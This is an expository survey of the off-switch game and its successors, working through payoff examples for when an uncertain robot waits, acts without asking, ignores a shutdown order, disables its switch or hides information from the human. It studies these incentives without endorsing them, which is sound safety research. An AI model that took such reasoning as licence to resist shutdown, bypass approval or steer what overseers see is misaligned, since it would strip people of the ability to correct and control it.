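# When a robot unsure of its objective has reason to influence the human's shutdown decision

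## The off-switch game and what it assumes about influence

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a single decision. A robot is considering an action, a human has a switch that can stop it, and the robot chooses whether to leave her able to use the switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the game in 2016, and much of the later formal work on whether AI systems will accept shutdown starts from it. Their main result is that a robot that wants whatever the human wants, but is unsure what that is, does best by leaving her able to use the switch. The robot in the game can take the decision away from her or leave it to her, but it can't influence what she decides, as real systems can when they talk to people, show them things and choose what to report.

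*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing spoke of keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with a goal is usually more likely to reach it if nobody interrupts it. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a capable coffee-fetching robot has a reason to keep people away from its switch, even without a built-in survival instinct.

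*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of a corrigible AI system and set four minimum conditions for it. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

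The condition about manipulation covers cases that the condition about shutdown misses. A system could stop at every press of the button and still make sure that nobody ever wanted to press it. Soares and colleagues therefore list psychological manipulation of the programmers alongside disabling the shutdown code and physically blocking the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets aside deception in general but keeps a ban on trying to prevent shutdown requests. He drops a ban on trying to cause them, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley had included, arguing that a system heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

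### Three moves and one shared payoff

The off-switch game is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one payoff that depends on a goal only the human knows. The robot has to learn about the goal by interacting with her. The formal template comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). (Inverse reinforcement learning is the technique of inferring someone's goal from their behaviour.) In that paper's definition, a parameter that never changes determines the human's reward, which the robot also receives. Only the human observes the parameter, at the start of the game. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described this as the simplest base case of an assistance game.

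The off-switch game cuts the template down to one round. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, written *a*, and so bypass the human.
- It can wait, written *w(a)*: it proposes the action, and she either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, written *s*.

The action is worth $U_a$ to the human, and shutdown is worth zero. Both players receive the same payoffs, which are as follows.

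| Robot's move | Human switches the robot off | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, *w(a)* | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Acts at once, *a* | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Switches itself off, *s* | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice affects the outcome only in the top row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use bypassing to mean any action that stops her from using the switch, "by whatever means". The robot therefore decides whether she has a say at all. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the model is meant for studying the incentive to escape oversight, so it has to include an option without oversight.

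The human knows $U_a$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) represents this by adding an opening move in which Nature draws $U_a$ and shows it only to the human. The setup assumes that the human can recognise what is good for her but cannot write her preferences down correctly, so some uncertainty remains however much she explains. The robot uses its distribution to compute the expected payoff of each move and picks the highest, and saying that it "wants" or "believes" something is shorthand for this process.

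### Why the robot waits

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. If it waits, and the human allows the action exactly when it is good for her, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than the next best option, acting at once.

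Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this margin Δ, the robot's incentive to wait. Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the human allows an action of value $U_a$. Then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0).$$

The first term is the expected payoff from waiting, which is the expectation of the action's value multiplied by the probability that the human allows it. The second is the expected payoff from acting at once or from switching off, whichever is higher. Their Theorem 1 concerns a rational human, who allows the action when $U_a \geq 0$ and switches the robot off otherwise. With such a human, Δ is never negative. If the robot also gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes of the action, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best move. The proof takes four steps.

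1. When the action is good, the rational human allows it and the payoff is $U_a$. When it is bad, she stops it and the payoff is 0. Either way the payoff from waiting is the larger of the two numbers, $\max(U_a, 0)$.
2. On average, then, waiting yields $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)]$.
3. In every single case $\max(U_a, 0)$ is at least $U_a$ and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$ and at least 0, which gives Δ ≥ 0.
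4. Waiting beats acting at once by the expected harm that she prevents, and beats switching off by the expected benefit that she lets through. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. If good and bad values both have positive probability, both amounts are above zero, and so is Δ.

In the running example, the expected harm prevented is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the expected benefit let through is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Δ is 4, as before.

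The theorem holds for any belief the robot may have, but the incentive to ask can be very small. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of a robot that considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. If the robot thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the robot is 90 per cent sure she will like the hotel, and the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so it still asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait, but that a robot with too much uncertainty produces less value for its user.

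In the running example, waiting is worth 6 because the human's press carries information. If a device that cut the power at random 40 per cent of the time replaced her, the robot would lose power just as often, but waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That is less than acting at once, because the device is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. The original paper makes the same point by contrasting a human at the switch with a bolt of lightning.

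For the same reason, uncertainty about the goal is not enough by itself. Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that a system unsure of its objective could still be incorrigible. They imagined one whose programmers tell it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It would be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would investigate. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it would consider their protest irrelevant to what it should maximise. The off-switch game avoids this objection by assuming that the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about what it is trying to maximise, and that this evidence is perfect.

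### Why influence gains nothing here

Suppose the robot can also say or show the human something that changes her response before she answers. The round still ends either with the action, worth $U_a$, or with shutdown, worth 0. Whatever either side does, the payoff in any given case is at most the larger of the two, so the average payoff is at most $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)]$. The robot already gets exactly that average by waiting for a rational, informed human to decide, without influencing her.

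Influence therefore cannot raise the payoff, and each wrong decision it causes lowers the payoff by the full size of $U_a$. Suppose the robot in the running example talks the human into allowing the action in a fraction *q* of the cases where it is bad for her. Waiting is then worth 6 − 4*q*. If the persuasion always works, *q* is 1 and the payoff is 2, the same as acting at once, because a human who will say yes to anything has in effect lost her switch. If the robot instead scares her into blocking a fraction *r* of the good actions, the payoff falls to 6 − 6*r*. True statements cannot raise the payoff either, because she already knows $U_a$.

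A robot with a fixed goal may be certain that the action is worth +10 and still expect a press with probability 0.4. Waiting is worth 6 to this robot as well, but talking her out of pressing would get it 10, so it would give up as much as 4 in value to be able to do so. The uncertain robot faces the same chance of a press and the same 6 from waiting, but would drop to 2 by talking her out of pressing. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of the fixed-goal case. If shutdown is worth too little to the system compared with carrying on, the system will give up some value to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers. One proposed repair, utility indifference, adjusts the payoffs so that the system gains nothing from a press or from its absence. The original off-switch paper reaches a matching conclusion, that a robot certain of $U_a$ finds waiting optimal only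 if the human is sure to choose as the robot would.

This gives the uncertain robot no motive to influence the human's decision, which is weaker than giving it a motive to refrain. If talking never changes her decision, the payoff stays at 6 and the robot is indifferent between talking and keeping quiet. If influencing her brings a small benefit from outside the game, the robot has no reason within the game to avoid it until she starts to choose wrongly.

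### What the argument takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered the game as a simplified model of more complex situations, and named communication, deception and physical coercion among the complications it leaves out. The argument that influence is worthless depends on six assumptions.

- The human knows $U_a$. Strictly, a little less will do. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that always waiting remains part of some best joint plan even when she does not know everything, provided the robot's observations add nothing to hers. Once the robot has private information, something it observes and she does not, her decision can no longer track the sign of $U_a$ perfectly, and there is room above what plain waiting achieves.

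- $U_a$ is fixed. Neth notes that a proposal might itself change what the human prefers, and that a robot might then have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose the robot could turn her dislike of the action, worth −10, into a mild liking worth +1, and suppose the payoff counts her new preference. Waiting would rise from 6 to 6.4. The ceiling itself has moved, so the proof that nothing can exceed it gives no protection.

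- Her response rule is outside the robot's reach. The function π enters the calculation as a given: the robot predicts her answer and cannot alter it. The theorem further requires π to be the rational rule, and a human who errs can remove the incentive to wait. For the confident hotel robot above, Neth finds that misleading answers in a little over 1.2 per cent of cases are enough.

- Waiting is free. The payoff table has the same $U_a$ for an action taken at once and for one taken after approval. In the running example a delay that costs more than 4 would make the robot bypass her. For the confident hotel robot anything above 0.5 would do.

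- Her press is the only source of information about the objective. The game's inventors say themselves that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts this as a third condition for deference, beside calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions carry real information.

- There is one round. Her answer settles this action and nothing afterwards, so the robot has no reason to care what it will later conclude from that answer. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that in a repeated version, which he studied with Smitha Milli, the robot's uncertainty falls over time, and a human who knows this may choose her early answers for what they teach. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) re-proves the result for a fully rational human in a single exchange and leaves repeated play for later work.

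When these assumptions fail, the robot may benefit from three kinds of action. It can change what the human sees or believes before she decides, which may help when she lacks information or makes mistakes. It can steer her answers or preferences, changing what there is to learn from her, which may help when her goal can shift or when one answer guides many later actions. It can also act before she answers, which may help when delay makes the outcome worse or when the robot can learn about her goal from other sources.

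Some of this influence is benign. A human who lacks a fact that the robot has will usually choose better once she hears it, and most people would want an assistant to tell her. But the shared payoff does not distinguish between informing her and misleading her. It gives the robot reason to say or withhold whatever will move her decision towards the outcome that the robot expects to be better for her.

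## Acting before the human can respond

A robot can bypass the human's decision without telling or showing her anything, either by acting before she answers or by staying on after she tells it to stop. In the basic off-switch game, neither benefits the robot, because her answer is always right, asking has no downside, and the game ends once she answers. This changes when asking has a downside, when the robot can learn about her goal from another source, or when more rounds follow.

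### A price on asking

In the running example, the action is worth +10 or −10, and the expected payoff is 6 if the robot waits and 2 if it acts at once. Suppose each question reduces the shared payoff by *c*, because it uses up the human's time or because delay does harm. Waiting is then worth 6 − *c*, so the robot asks only while *c* is below 4. More generally, it asks only while *c* is below Δ, its incentive to wait.

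The loss from waiting for the human's answer, *c*, also determines how sure the robot must be before it stops asking. If *p* is the robot's probability that the action is good, asking is worth 10*p* − *c*, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10, and switching off is worth 0. Asking is therefore the best option only when *p* is between *c*/10 and 1 − *c*/10. If *c* is 1, a robot that is more than 90 per cent sure the action is good acts without asking, and one that is less than 10 per cent sure switches itself off.

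These losses add up over a long task. A kitchen robot that sought approval before lifting each plate would pass any test of deference, but it would be close to useless because it would ask hundreds of questions, most of them about actions it was already almost sure of. A robot that maximises the shared payoff skips those questions. This robot isn't obviously incorrigible. Although it bypasses the human each time it skips a question, it still learns from her answers and stops when she tells it to, and none of the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility requires a system to ask permission.

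*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that makes this comparison. REVOIR treats a conversation as an assistance game. A language model lists guesses at what the user wants, simulates the user's possible answers to a question, and estimates how much better the robot would do after hearing them. The robot asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting now. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, nearly as many as a robot that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. The penalty was only 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1.

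When the user can correct the robot afterwards, REVOIR asks even less often. In the running example, suppose she can undo a bad action so that she loses 1 instead of 10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, while asking first is worth 5.5, including a penalty of 0.5 for asking, so the robot acts. If she can't undo the action, acting at once is worth only 2, so the robot asks. A robot that mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one will therefore act when it should have asked.

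Language models that don't make this calculation also skip asking questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave ambiguous requests to GPT-5.4-mini, it rarely asked for clarification at the higher reasoning settings, and its answers scored lower for correctness than REVOIR's. They suspect the model used the extra reasoning to polish its answer. So a system that doesn't ask may not have weighed the value of the human's answer against the drawbacks of getting it.

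A deadline also lowers the value of waiting for the human. Suppose that with probability *t* her answer comes too late for the action to be useful. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *t*), and the robot bypasses her if *t* exceeds two thirds. One remedy is to let the robot go ahead at the last useful moment if she hasn't replied. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *t*) + 2*t*, which never falls below the 2 it would get by acting immediately, so the robot gains nothing by acting early. But she then cannot stop the robot whenever she is too slow to reply.

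*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step the robot either acts or asks, while the human independently decides whether to trust it or check. Asking and checking both carry a penalty. The human's check takes effect only if the robot asks, so she can't override it when it acts. Overman and Bayati tested this on a grid where a robot, trained before lava appeared on its usual route, had to reach a goal. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and checking. A second learning program played the human, and when it checked, it made the robot take a random safe step. The two programs started by asking and checking about half the time. By the end of training they did so 28.2 per cent of the time, mostly near the lava, and violations had fallen from about 15 per cent to zero.

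Those penalties determine how much danger goes unchecked. Setting aside effects on later steps, a question and a check together subtract 0.2 from the payoff, so they are worthwhile once the chance of entering lava exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent. If the designer had set the lava penalty at 5 instead of 50, the threshold would have been 4 per cent. Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, a switch from asking to acting that benefits the robot cannot harm the human. This is true almost by definition when the two share a payoff, so the guarantee depends on how well the penalties in that payoff are set.

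The robot also has no reason to ask a question if it expects the answer to change nothing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects that a shelf will collapse if it goes ahead with a retrieval. The collapse would be a loss of 840 to a safety-minded operator, and asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator understands a request as a warning, the robot should ask whenever the probability that she is safety-minded exceeds 100/840, about 0.12. But suppose she treats requests as routine and believes there is only a 30 per cent chance of a hazard. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the retrieval and would approve it. Knowing this, the robot goes ahead without asking, and the shelf collapses.

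Tong also considers a robot that asks anyway so that the human will heed it in later rounds. If its warnings take effect only from the next round, the threshold rises to 0.12 divided by the discount factor, which is the weight given to a payoff one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13.

All these incentives would weaken if asking the human took less time or effort. The robot could ask her to approve a whole plan at once, but long plans are hard to judge, so she will make mistakes more often.

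### Learning from somewhere else

Suppose she gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e.$$

If asking also costs *c*, the robot does better by acting at once whenever 10*e* + *c* exceeds 4.

A robot with another source of information can also disable its switch and consult that source before it decides, an option that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised. The source could be a record of her past choices. If the source errs at rate *f*, following it is worth 6 − 10*f*, so the robot gains by bypassing her whenever *f* is below her error rate, *e*. With *e* at 10 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, waiting is worth 5 and disabling the switch is worth 5.5.

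If the robot consults the source and then lets the human decide, it gets at most 5.11, assuming the two make their mistakes independently, because she would block some good actions that the source had cleared. If the robot hears both and decides for itself, it gets 5.5 again. It follows the source whenever the two disagree, since the source is more accurate, so her answer never changes what it does.

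This incentive disappears when the human is rational and waiting carries no penalty, because waiting already earns the maximum of 6, which even a perfect source can only match. The robot has a strict reason to disable the switch only if the human makes mistakes, asking her lowers the payoff, or her answer may come too late.

Neth argues that a robot which values information need not defer to the person who has it. Deferring gives the robot her answer but takes away its choice, since it can't go ahead if she refuses. For his confident hotel robot, booking at once is worth 40. If the owner's answers mislead 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and keeping the choice is worth exactly 40, because the robot would book the hotel whatever she said.

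Her earlier orders can serve as the other source. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a repeated game in which the human gives an order each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot estimates her goal from all her orders so far. They prove that the best such robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she makes mistakes, the robot starts to overrule her as its estimate improves, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns.

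The robot's choice depends on what it believes about the error rates. A robot that puts its source's error rate at 2 per cent and the human's at 10 per cent expects 5.8 from disabling the switch and 5 from waiting. If the source in fact errs 30 per cent of the time, disabling the switch brings 3. Milli and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own robot. When its model of the human's goal left out things she cared about, it obeyed less than it should have, and simple obedience could have served her better. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more. They recommend erring in that direction until the models can be trusted.

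### Outlasting the order

Suppose the off-switch game lasts 100 rounds instead of one, and the robot has two possible actions, *a* and *b*. Each use of *a* is worth −1 to the human and each use of *b* is worth +1, but the robot knows neither value. In any round, the robot can act, propose an action, do nothing, or switch itself off permanently. The human can answer a proposal only by allowing it or ordering shutdown, and the robot decides whether to carry out the order.

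In round one, the robot proposes *a*, and the human orders shutdown. The robot correctly infers that *a* is bad for her. In a one-round game, it would have every reason to switch off, but 99 rounds remain. Switching off would yield 0, but if the robot does nothing this round and proposes *b* in the next, she will agree, and the remaining rounds will yield 99.

The robot doesn't need to know in advance that *b* is good. Asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and a rational human will refuse *b* if it is bad, so the expected payoff from staying on is 99 times the probability that *b* is good. That is more than zero even if the probability is only 1 per cent. The robot will therefore ignore her shutdown order as long as it has something left to propose, even though she is rational, it has no other source of information, and they share every payoff.

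She has no way to reject *a* without also ending the game. A third reply, "wait", lets her reject *a* but keep the robot on. A rational human who knows that *b* is worth having will now say "wait", and she will order shutdown only when nothing the robot could still propose would be worth doing. The robot then loses nothing by obeying, since shutting down and staying on to hear more refusals both bring 0. Even the smallest penalty for asking again would give it a reason to shut down.

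This repair assumes that she knows the value of every action the robot might still propose, including those it has never mentioned, and that she never says "shut down" when she should say "wait". The robot must also believe both things. Suppose that after she orders a shutdown, the robot thinks there is a probability δ that *b* is good and she overlooked it. One more question is then worth 99δ − *c*. If *c* is 1, the robot obeys only if δ is at most about 1 per cent. With 1,000 rounds left, the limit is 0.1 per cent, so the more rounds remain, the more the robot must trust her judgement in order to obey.

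Tong avoids this problem by making each shutdown last only one round. Obeying then gives up nothing in later rounds, so the robot has no reason to keep running after the order. But such a switch can only cancel single actions, not shut a robot down permanently. In August 2026, *The Veto Variable* reported that its author knew of no analysis of the repeated game against a human who plans strategically.

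### When nothing is left to learn

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot learns. In the running example, Δ is ten times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it is 4 when the robot is 60 per cent sure that the action is good, 1 at 90 per cent and 0.1 at 99 per cent. Once the robot is certain, Δ is zero, and waiting for a rational human is no better than acting at once. Bypassing the human is then better if the human wrongly refuses even one good action in a thousand, or if asking lowers the payoff by even 0.01.

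If the robot has learned her goal correctly, losing this incentive may do little harm. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it may still lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. It is worse if the robot has become certain of the wrong goal. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of goals the robot considers possible removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The robot can then explain her protests without revising its estimate of her goal, for instance by concluding that she is making a mistake.

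The online article *updated deference* argues that a robot can have a reason to avoid shutdown well before it has finished learning its objective. Suppose that three goals are equally likely to be the human's, and the robot compares three plans. Acting now on a compromise between the goals is worth 4. Letting her shut it down and pursue her goal without it is worth 7. Staying on, learning her goal by watching her, and then pursuing it with greater skill is worth 10. The robot prefers shutdown to acting now, but it prefers learning to both, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain.

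Making the robot believe that it can't learn the human's goal by watching her would also remove its reason to let her take over, because it would have no reason to expect her to pursue the goal well without it. So it matters where the learning leads. If it reliably led to her real goal, a robot that resisted shutdown to finish learning would be doing what she wanted. The article says that, as of 2017, nobody had found a way to specify such a learning process. Carey therefore looks for guarantees that depend on fewer things going right, such as one small, verified component that ensures the robot obeys shutdown commands even if its picture of her goal is wrong.

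### How bad these failures are

Many of these failures would arguably be mild. A robot that acts without asking, to avoid the loss from asking, does so only when the harm the human would have prevented is, on average, smaller than that loss. The robot that ignores her order in the 100-round game does nothing for a round and then asks about something else, and it never takes the action she refused. If incorrigible robots mostly pause, ask again or skip trivial questions, it may be more useful to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree and work out how much of it is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

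This reassurance doesn't extend to a robot that disables its switch because it trusts another source more than it trusts the human. That robot will sometimes take an action she would have stopped. The limit on harm from skipped questions also holds only if the robot's probabilities are right. If asking a question loses 1 unit of value and a bad action loses 10, a robot that is 95 per cent sure an action is good expects to lose 0.5 on average by not asking. If such actions are good only half the time, the average loss is 5.

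Neth adds that a single failure to defer can do lasting harm when the action is irreversible. He uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and thinks the human's answer might mislead it goes ahead without asking. Whether it does so depends on its initial beliefs, which Neth expects to be as hard for designers to get right as its goal.

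## The file deletion game, in which waiting is itself a message

A robot that knows something the human does not can have a reason to act without asking her, even when she is rational, asking carries no penalty, and the game lasts one round. Waiting can also change her beliefs, because she can infer what the robot must have seen if it chose to ask.

Garber and colleagues study this in the partially observable off-switch game. A state of the world is drawn at random, and each player sees some part of it. The robot then has its usual three moves, and the shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Each player knows the rules and what kind of thing the other can see, but not what the other has seen. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, meaning the two players' strategies that together give the highest expected shared payoff.

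### Legacy code and modern code

In the main example, a human asks the robot to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot is equally likely to write legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the robot knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

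| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system fails harmlessly.

Suppose the robot always waits. The human knows her version but has to guess the code. On version 1.0 she expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 2, so she agrees. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

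Suppose the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does better.

The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. When the robot always waits, the human blocks that code and loses 3. Her decision is sound given what she knows, because the code could be modern. On version 2.0, bypassing her does no extra harm, because she would have approved the legacy code anyway.

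The robot's payoff is exactly the human's, it gets nothing extra for staying on, and it follows a rule that she knows. It takes the decision about legacy code away from her because, on average, she is better off that way.

### What she learns from being asked

If the human knows that the robot asks only about modern code, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. On version 1.0, she expected −1 from agreeing before the request and expects −5 after it. By waiting, the robot can therefore pass her one bit of information about what it saw, which Garber and colleagues call implicit communication.

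In the file deletion game, that bit changes her belief but not her answer, since she would have refused on version 1.0 anyway. With a small change to the table, the robot can change her answer just by choosing when to ask. Suppose modern code on version 1.0 loses only 2 instead of 5. If the robot always waits, she expects 0.5 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she approves everything and the payoff is 5/4. If the robot asks only about modern code and she understands why, she refuses on version 1.0 and the payoff is again 7/4. If it follows the same rule but she reads nothing into the request, she approves the modern code on version 1.0 and the payoff falls back to 5/4.

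This kind of message works only if the robot sometimes doesn't ask. In Tong's warehouse, a request is a warning only if the robot doesn't ask about sound shelves. A safety-minded operator who gets a request then stops the robot, no matter how rare she thought collapses were. If a rule meant to keep her in charge made the robot ask about every shelf, she would learn nothing from a request and would approve the retrieval that brings the shelf down. Tong therefore suggests designing the interface to keep requests rare enough to be informative.

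The robot and the human must also agree on what it means when the robot waits. Suppose each privately sees a 1 or a 2, all four combinations are equally likely, and the action is worth +2 if their numbers differ and −1 if they match. If the robot always waits and the human approves everything, they average 1/2. They average 3/4 if the robot acts at once on a 1 and waits on a 2, and she approves only when she has a 1. The same plan with the numbers swapped works equally well. But if she follows one plan and the robot follows the other, they average 0, which is worse than if the robot always waited. Garber and colleagues note that optimal pairs of plans may also be intractable to compute, so two players might not find the same one by reasoning alone.

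### When the robot can always wait

Full deference returns if the robot's observation adds no information about the state beyond the human's. If instead her observation adds nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits.

Communication can produce either situation. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages before anyone acts, and sending them doesn't affect the payoff. If the robot has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, it can tell her everything it saw and then leave every decision to her. In the file deletion game, it needs only two messages, "legacy" and "modern". She then approves all compatible code and no other code, and the payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible given the table.

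They also reach 2 if she tells the robot her version and it never waits, so the payoff doesn't show which of them should make the decision. A designer who wants the human to make it would have to let the robot report information to her as well as collect it from her. If both can report in full, the payoffs are equal, and even a tiny penalty for asking, as in the previous section, would favour acting without her.

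### Partial improvements can backfire

Garber and colleagues show that moving towards this condition doesn't always make the robot wait more. They use a variant with three equally likely versions of the operating system. The robot knows whether its code is type A or type B, which are also equally likely.

| Human's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
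| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she sees only the first digit of her version. She refuses if it is a 1, because running the code is then worth −3/4 on average, and agrees if it is a 2. The robot does best by waiting every time, for a payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Once she can see the full version number, she agrees on 1.1 and 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. Those answers are always right for type B code, but for type A code they allow the outcome worth −2 and block the one worth +1. The robot therefore runs type A code at once and waits only on type B, which raises the payoff to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Waiting every time would give 7/6. She has learned more and is better off, yet the robot leaves fewer decisions to her. Her best answers are the same whether or not she infers anything from a request, so the result doesn't depend on subtle coordination.

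Keeping the robot ignorant doesn't reliably help either. Suppose a bug-fixing assistant can tell whether a programmer's code has few, some or many bugs, and it waits in the first two cases but acts at once in the third. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", its best choice may be to act at once in both cases, because acting is good on average across the two.

More surprisingly, letting the robot tell her more can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove that one additional message can change the robot's behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting. In the version of their example below, the robot sees one of three kinds of case, X, Y or Z. X and Y are rare, and Z is common. The human sees a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely. Each entry in the table is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of that kind of case, so the entries in a row can be added.

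| Human sees | X (rare) | Y (rare) | Z (common) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

(The original has 1 in place of 1.5. With that figure, waiting every time would do exactly as well as waiting rarely.)

1. With no way to send information, the robot does best to wait every time. The human approves only when she sees a 4, and the payoff is 30/4 = 7.5. Running Z at once would bring slightly less, about 7.4.
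2. With two messages, the robot can label X and Y. She approves X on 1 and 4 and approves Y on 2 and 4, which contributes 15 each. No message is left for Z. If the robot waited on Z as well, it would have to use the label for X or Y, and her answer would follow what suits that rare kind. Z would then contribute 9, while running it at once contributes 9.5. So the robot runs Z without asking, and the payoff is 39.5/4, or about 9.9.
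3. With three messages, it can label everything, and it waits every time again.

If X and Y each come up once in 200 games, the second message cuts the robot's waiting from every game to one game in 100. The robot still waits in every case where the human could prevent a large loss, because at those odds a bad action loses 2,000 in an X or Y case but only about 1 in a Z case.

That would be reassuring if the payoff included everything she cares about. But Garber and colleagues point out that most payoff functions can't express every human preference, so a strategy that maximises the payoff may not be the one she would prefer overall. For example, she might value having a say, which the payoffs in these tables don't include. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often games like these arise in practice, since they built their examples to prove that such reversals are possible.

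### A human who ignores the request

So far, more information has never lowered the payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that it never does when both players follow an optimal pair of policies. But it can when the human decides only on what she has seen and infers nothing from the robot's choice to wait. They consider this a more realistic model of limited human reasoning, and the robot can do no better than adapt to her behavior.

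In the next game, all six combinations are equally likely. The human sees the number and the robot sees the letter.

| Human sees | Robot sees A | Robot sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

On a 2 she expects −1/2 and refuses, so she approves only on a 1. The robot does best by waiting every time, and the payoff is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

Suppose instead that she can see only whether the number is a 3. When it isn't, she expects a payoff of (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 1/4, so she approves. The robot waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, which avoids the −3. The payoff is now (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2, so both of them do better even though she knows less.

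A robot that could choose what this human sees would therefore have a reason to hide the difference between 1 and 2 from her. It would be doing so for her benefit, by the only measure of benefit it has, but she would be approving actions she would have refused if she had known the facts. The robot in this game cannot control what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers robots that can interfere with what the human observes.

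The robot has no reason to hide anything if the human learns to interpret its behaviour. Suppose she sees the full number and knows that the robot waits only on A. She then approves on both 1 and 2, and the payoff is 1/2 with nothing hidden. If the robot can also tell her the letter and she takes it into account, the payoff rises to 4/6, so informing her is better than hiding information. Hiding information raises the payoff only because this human ignores everything the robot tells her, whether in words or by waiting.

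She may learn from results instead. In Tong's warehouse, nine in ten retrievals from a damaged shelf end with a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens with a sound shelf. One such accident is enough to convince an operator who had ignored every request, but by then the accident has already caused damage.

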